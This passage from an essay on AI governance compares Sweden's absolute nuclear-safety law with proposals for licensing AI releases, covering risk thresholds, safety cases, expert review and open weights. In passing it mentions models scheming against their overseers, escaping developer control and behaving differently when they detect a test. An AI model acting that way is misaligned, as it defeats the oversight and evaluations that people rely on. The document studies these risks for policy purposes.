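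Critics consider these steps far too small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's positions on state laws and legal liability but calls Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near a cliff in thick fog, whose driver needs to stop rather than slow down. In one scenario Häggström considers, dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models, so six 14-day waiting periods would add only 84 days.

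The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike a release rule, the ban would apply before anyone built such a system. Some supporters propose enforcing it through an international agreement. They accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

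Such a ban has the advantage of not relying on a developer to contain a system that might already be too capable to control. But it would be difficult to end, because researchers cannot test a superintelligence that does not exist and would have to rely on theory and weaker models. The statement also does not name a body that would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that developers can build it safely. His concern about authoritarian states is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against a verifiable international agreement. It also does not rule out stricter national rules. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

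On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

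The warnings make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as imaginary. But they do not prove that any particular model is unsafe, and some of the same leaders say careful development can make the risks very small. California does not require developers to prove a model safe before building or releasing it, so the groups are asking a judge to impose a restriction that legislators have not adopted.

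## Which lessons carry over from reactor fuelling to AI releases

Like a utility that wanted to fuel a reactor in 1977, a developer that wants to release a model today has to persuade someone that a system will stay safe in conditions nobody has fully observed. Many authors have compared AI regulation with nuclear regulation, although usually with weapons or power stations in mind.

### Earlier comparisons

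*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control atomic energy, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation come closest to the Stipulation Act. Some of these recommend "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to demonstrate that certain risks stay below existing limits. Hatz calls this a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation.

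Other authors start from the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply their experience of systems such as aircraft flight control to the safety frameworks of AI companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American rules on what a reactor application must contain. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) covers AI use in the nuclear industry and suggests that it will be hard to provide the certainty that nuclear applications need with traditional safety cases.

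Hatz's review covers four areas, none of which is waste disposal, so the lessons below are inferences from the Swedish record, although several authors make related points about AI. The lessons are also tentative, because Sweden passed only one Stipulation Act and we can't observe what would have happened under a different law. Hatz argues that comparisons with nuclear policy can still help when the technologies differ, since it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

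### Who decides what is safe enough

Sweden's Parliament demanded absolute safety but set no dose limit, so KBS chose one. In October 1978 ministers reduced the remaining test to a list of rock properties, which they took from KBS's own safety analysis. An AI law that asked only for "safe" models or "acceptable" risks would also leave the limit undefined, and a developer with a model ready for release would have a strong incentive to set its own.

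*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that society should settle the acceptable level of risk before anyone writes a safety case, which then has to show that the system stays within that level. The argument draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide whether to accept them. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life.

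Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set targets for its safeguards, because a safety case is supposed to test a claim against a limit set elsewhere. The criticism is too strong if it covers every target. Engineers have to work out how reliable a filter must be from the overall risk limit, and they know the system best. The problem arises when the applicant also supplies that limit, as KBS did.

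Anthropic has proposed a more definite standard. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the company's draft for American lawmakers would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

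The reported threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. An official who acted on any chance of such harm could block almost every advanced model, while one who waited until it was probable would block very few. The Stipulation Act had the same gap, because it did not specify whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harmful dose was acceptable.

Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) call the draft autocratic because it lets technology companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable. They object mainly to who chose the number, and legislators could answer that objection by debating the figure and setting their own.

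A harder objection is that nobody may be able to measure a model against the limit. KBS could at least compare its 13 millirem with the ICRP's recommendation. Safety engineers grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed, and the strictest grade that Khlaaf and Myers West list allows at most one failure in 10,000. If every test attack were independent, the rule of three would require this many attempts without a single success:

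*n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000*

Real attackers learn from each attempt, so even 30,000 failed attacks would not establish the claim. A numerical requirement that no one can check may offer little more protection than a vaguely worded one.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, partly avoids this problem. It would have public agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the US Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Reviewers can check whether a safeguard is in place more easily than they can calculate the chance of a catastrophe. The agencies would still have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, but they would do so before any particular developer was waiting for an answer.

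### Pressure from finished models

Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 were almost complete when their owners applied, and each week of delay was expensive. A developer that has finished training a model has also spent a lot of money that it can recover only by using the model. AI companies may be under even more time pressure, because a reactor that starts two years late can still run for decades, whereas competitors may overtake a model held back for six months. Officials who see AI as a contest between countries will feel some of this pressure too.

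However, a developer can still use an unreleased model internally, whereas a reactor without fuel sits idle. The developer can also retrain the model or add safeguards, then apply again within weeks. A refusal should therefore be less costly than it was in Sweden, especially if the state owes no compensation.

Internal use has its own dangers, though, and it is hard to police because a company can hide it far more easily than a Swedish utility could have hidden a running reactor. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours government approval of advanced models, warns that a company could secretly use a model internally, omit the required protections or deploy a different model from the one regulators approved.

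The pressure therefore carries over in a weaker form, which is a reason to begin the review before the developer has paid for training. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules that include independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A check just before deployment would catch dangerous models that earlier reviews had missed, but it would also come when a refusal costs the most.

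### Narrow questions

After October 1978 SKI considered only the new evidence about the rock, so nobody reconsidered the doubts about titanium before the permits were issued. An AI safety case can become too narrow in the same way.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, could not lead to severe harm. The argument covered the model's use inside Google. Customers who buy access use the model without the oversight that the argument relies on. A regulator that asked only whether the argument was sound could conclude that it was and still know little about customers' use of the model.

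*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that has the same defect as the Swedish condition on the rock. The tool produces a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

Narrowing a question is often the only way to answer it. Drillers in Sweden could investigate a body of rock but had no way to investigate absolute safety. Similarly, a reviewer who had to settle every doubt about a chatbot at once might never finish. Sweden's mistake was to let the other questions lapse. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a list of the claims it has not yet accepted and withholding approval until someone has dealt with each one.

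### Regulators and the experts they hire

SKI hired eight geologists because it lacked the expertise to judge the boreholes itself, and its board then accepted the site against the advice of seven of them. AI regulators could easily lack the necessary expertise too, because AI companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced models.

According to Elam and Sundqvist, when experts disagreed, Swedish politicians picked the "right" expert for the policy they wanted. A regulator with its own specialists can examine the reasons for a disagreement, so it has less need to choose between experts. According to Hatz, several authors want deep technical expertise inside the regulator. Some would let private auditors check a company's management and security but have a public body run the most safety-critical tests of the models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes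 placing independent examiners inside the companies, as is done at large banks and nuclear power plants.

A regulator must still be free to reject its experts' advice, or the experts become the real decision-makers. The majority on SKI's board did so because it thought the other barriers could make up for imperfect rock, which was outside the geologists' task. Eight other geologists might also have reached a different conclusion. Requiring the regulator to answer in writing each serious objection it rejects would probably be enough. A board that had to explain why seven geologists were wrong about the fracture zones might have asked for more drilling.

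### A promising method and a working safeguard

In 1979 Swedish engineers had good reason to expect to find a safe disposal method, but they did not yet have one. An AI developer may be in a similar position when a safeguard works on a small research model, or when its staff have only outlined a safety case. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that researchers had published sketches of AI safety cases but no company had yet published a comprehensive one. Anthropic's August 2026 report is much more detailed, but it relies on some claims that the company describes as uncertain.

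The difference did little harm in Sweden, because nobody needed a repository until decades after the reactors started. But a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a weapon has to work on the day of release, so a reasonable hope of building one later is worth far less.

### Deadlines and research

The Stipulation Act led the utilities to do work they would probably not have done so soon. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), affirmative safety should have a similar effect, because developers might compete to produce the best safety cases and invent better safety techniques along the way.

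The Swedish record only partly supports this expectation. The deadline left KBS no time for basic research, which AI safety still needs, so a short deadline for AI developers might mainly produce longer arguments based on existing tests. Companies also have to believe that a refusal is possible. KBS drilled the extra holes at Sternö only after the Government had turned down the first applications.

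### Permission with a cap

One member of SKI's board wanted to let the reactors start but limit total waste while geologists continued their work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* similarly suggests that affirmative safety could encourage phased releases. A developer might begin with a few thousand customers whose identities it had checked, then expand if the evidence stayed good.

How much a smaller release helps depends on how the harm grows with use. If a success rate of one in 1,000 is still possible after 3,000 failed test attacks, 100 real attacks could produce up to 0.1 successes on average, and 10,000 could produce up to 10. A smaller release therefore reduces the expected number of successes, provided that the tests resemble the real attacks.

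But a single successful attack could be enough for a catastrophe, and a cap on users does not limit how bad it might be, whereas burying less waste does limit the worst leak. Carefully chosen customers are also unlikely to include determined attackers, so a trial without incidents may reveal little about a public release. A developer would press for a higher limit as soon as the trial had gone well for a few weeks. A cap works best against harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because the developer can notice them and stop.

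### Differences between hosted models and published weights

Four differences between reactors and AI change how far these lessons apply. Their effects depend on whether the developer runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights.

| Difference from the Swedish case | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| No safe way to wait after a mistake | Favours caps, because the developer can withdraw the model | Rules out caps and strengthens the demand for a working safeguard first |
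| Weaker scientific theory | Strengthens the need for an expert regulator; weakens the hope that a deadline will produce the answers | The same, and users can alter the model after the review |
| Releases every few months | Strengthens the case for setting the standard early; makes long reviews impractical | Matters less, because publication can follow a period of hosted use |
| Deliberate misuse | Strengthens the warning about narrow questions | Strengthens it further, because the developer cannot watch or block users |

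**Waiting and recall.** Sweden could correct its plans because the spent fuel stayed in guarded pools. The developer of a hosted model can also correct a mistake by changing the model or switching it off, although it cannot take back help the model has already given. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as fuelling a reactor was, but the reactor's owner knew where the waste was, while anyone may hold a copy of public weights. Hatz cites the view of Sastry and colleagues that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

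A safety case for published weights cannot rely on monitoring by the developer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* describes two kinds of argument that would still help people who use the model elsewhere. One would show that the model is incapable of the harm without assuming any outside control. The other would show that the model's aims are good enough to make it safe in any setting, but the paper identifies no existing case that does this.

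**Scientific theory.** Two geologists can use Darcy's law to find out exactly which number they disagree about. AI developers have no comparable equation for predicting a model's behaviour from its training. Current models are built with deep learning, and Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) write in *When code isn't law* that regulators cannot directly analyse or specify such systems, or audit them against regulations. They still think the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power offer a useful starting point.

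The contrast is easy to overstate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025) describes a tension between the science of what happens near buried waste and calculations of how a whole repository will perform. Some analysts have concluded from such calculations that the durability of the fuel or glass matters little to overall safety. At Sternö, too, the experts agreed on the physics but disagreed about rock that nobody had drilled.

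AI developers have one advantage over KBS, which is that they can test exact copies of the finished product thousands of times, while nobody can run a repository for 100,000 years. The advantage is smaller if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It also shrinks after the model is published, because users can retrain it into something the reviewers never saw.

**Speed.** The Government spent almost ten months reviewing KBS-1. In that time, a developer that released a model every three months would release three more. The present repository took far longer, and the opinions the Government received on it ran to several tens of thousands of pages, according to Lindahl's *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel*, an article from a Swedish law firm. No regulator could repeat such a review for every model.

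A safety case that continues from one model to the next would save time, because reviewers could concentrate on what had changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that safety cases in established industries last from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Reviewers would have to check that old evidence still applied, which the Swedish Government seems not to have done for Sternö before it licensed two more reactors.

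Developers could first offer a model as a hosted service for several months, then publish the weights only if no serious problems appeared. This would give reviewers some of the time that the storage pools gave SKB, although a monitored trial would not reveal everything people might do without monitoring.

**Misuse.** Unlike groundwater, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. Reviewers of KBS-2 did worry that people might dig up the copper, but only in the distant future. Attempts to misuse an AI model can begin within hours of its release. The developer of a hosted model can look for suspicious conversations, block accounts and repair its filters. But when the weights are public, attackers can remove the protections and make as many attempts as they like in private.

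The risk of misuse also makes open review harder. Sweden could send KBS-1 to 47 Swedish and foreign bodies without helping anyone damage a repository. A complete account of how a model's filters fail could help attackers, so developers would have to keep parts of the safety case confidential. Fewer outsiders could then check it for errors, so the regulator's own expertise would matter more for both kinds of release.

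### Whether an absolute standard can do useful work

Swedish politicians disagreed about whether the words "absolutely safe" amounted to a ban. A similar dispute has begun over AI. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* acknowledges that safety cases may not provide enough confidence within a reasonable time, which might hold up every release that depends on them or lead companies to ignore their commitments. The paper suggests introducing the requirement gradually, as AI safety cases improve.

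The fear of a hidden ban came up in the argument over the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, collects the main exchanges. Dean Ball, a critic of the call, objected specifically to a ban "until proven safe" and could not see how existing research could continue under it. He would have said nothing if the statement had opposed ever building such a system. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

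Ball has a point if the proof has to be literal. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists what provably safe AI would need:

- a precise, formal definition of safe behaviour
- a model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions
- a way to verify that the system meets the definition in that world
- monitoring and backup protections once the system is in use.

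The first two are especially difficult for a general chatbot, because someone would have to define "do no harm" exactly and predict what millions of users might do with the answers. No general-purpose model could meet a law that required this today.

Sweden's experience points to the opposite danger, because nobody applied the Act literally and all six reactors eventually got their permits. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that borrowed safety language can give AI systems "a veneer of safety". An absolute standard makes this worse, since the public may believe that reviewers have ruled out all harm when they have only found the risk acceptable.

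Supporters of a demanding standard reply that a goal can be useful before anyone knows how to apply it. Max Tegmark told Ball that people were right to want child labour banned before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz supports the statement but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept reducing the risk to a tolerable level.

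Waste disposal specialists have moved in the same direction. At a workshop, Lucy Bailey of Britain's Nuclear Waste Services described uncertainty as incomplete knowledge, which is different from ignorance (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2023). Bailey argued that people can make confident decisions despite substantial uncertainty if they describe and manage it properly. An applicant can complete that task, but it cannot meet a demand for certainty.

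Although nobody could fully meet its standard, the Stipulation Act led to the first detailed design for direct disposal and to a refusal that forced the utilities to drill. But these results probably came mostly from the burden of proof and the threat of an empty reactor, and a law with a stated dose limit could have kept both. The word "absolutely" mattered more for politics, because it helped three parties with opposite aims agree on a law. An AI bill may need a similar compromise, but if legislators settle for such a word, other people will decide what standard developers actually have to meet.

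Timing also seems to affect whether an absolute standard works as a ban or a formality. California's demanding condition has kept out reactors that nobody had started building, while Sweden found a way to approve reactors that were almost ready. By analogy, a requirement for complete safety before anyone starts building a superintelligence would probably act as a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. If the same requirement applied to a finished hosted model, officials would probably interpret it loosely enough for the model to pass.

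A near-absolute standard may be best suited to the publication of model weights. Published weights can't be recalled, and a developer refused permission to publish often loses less because it can still sell access to the model. The rule would most hurt companies whose business depends on open models and researchers who need the weights, including for safety work. It would therefore need a clear threshold limiting it to models whose misuse could cause exceptional harm.
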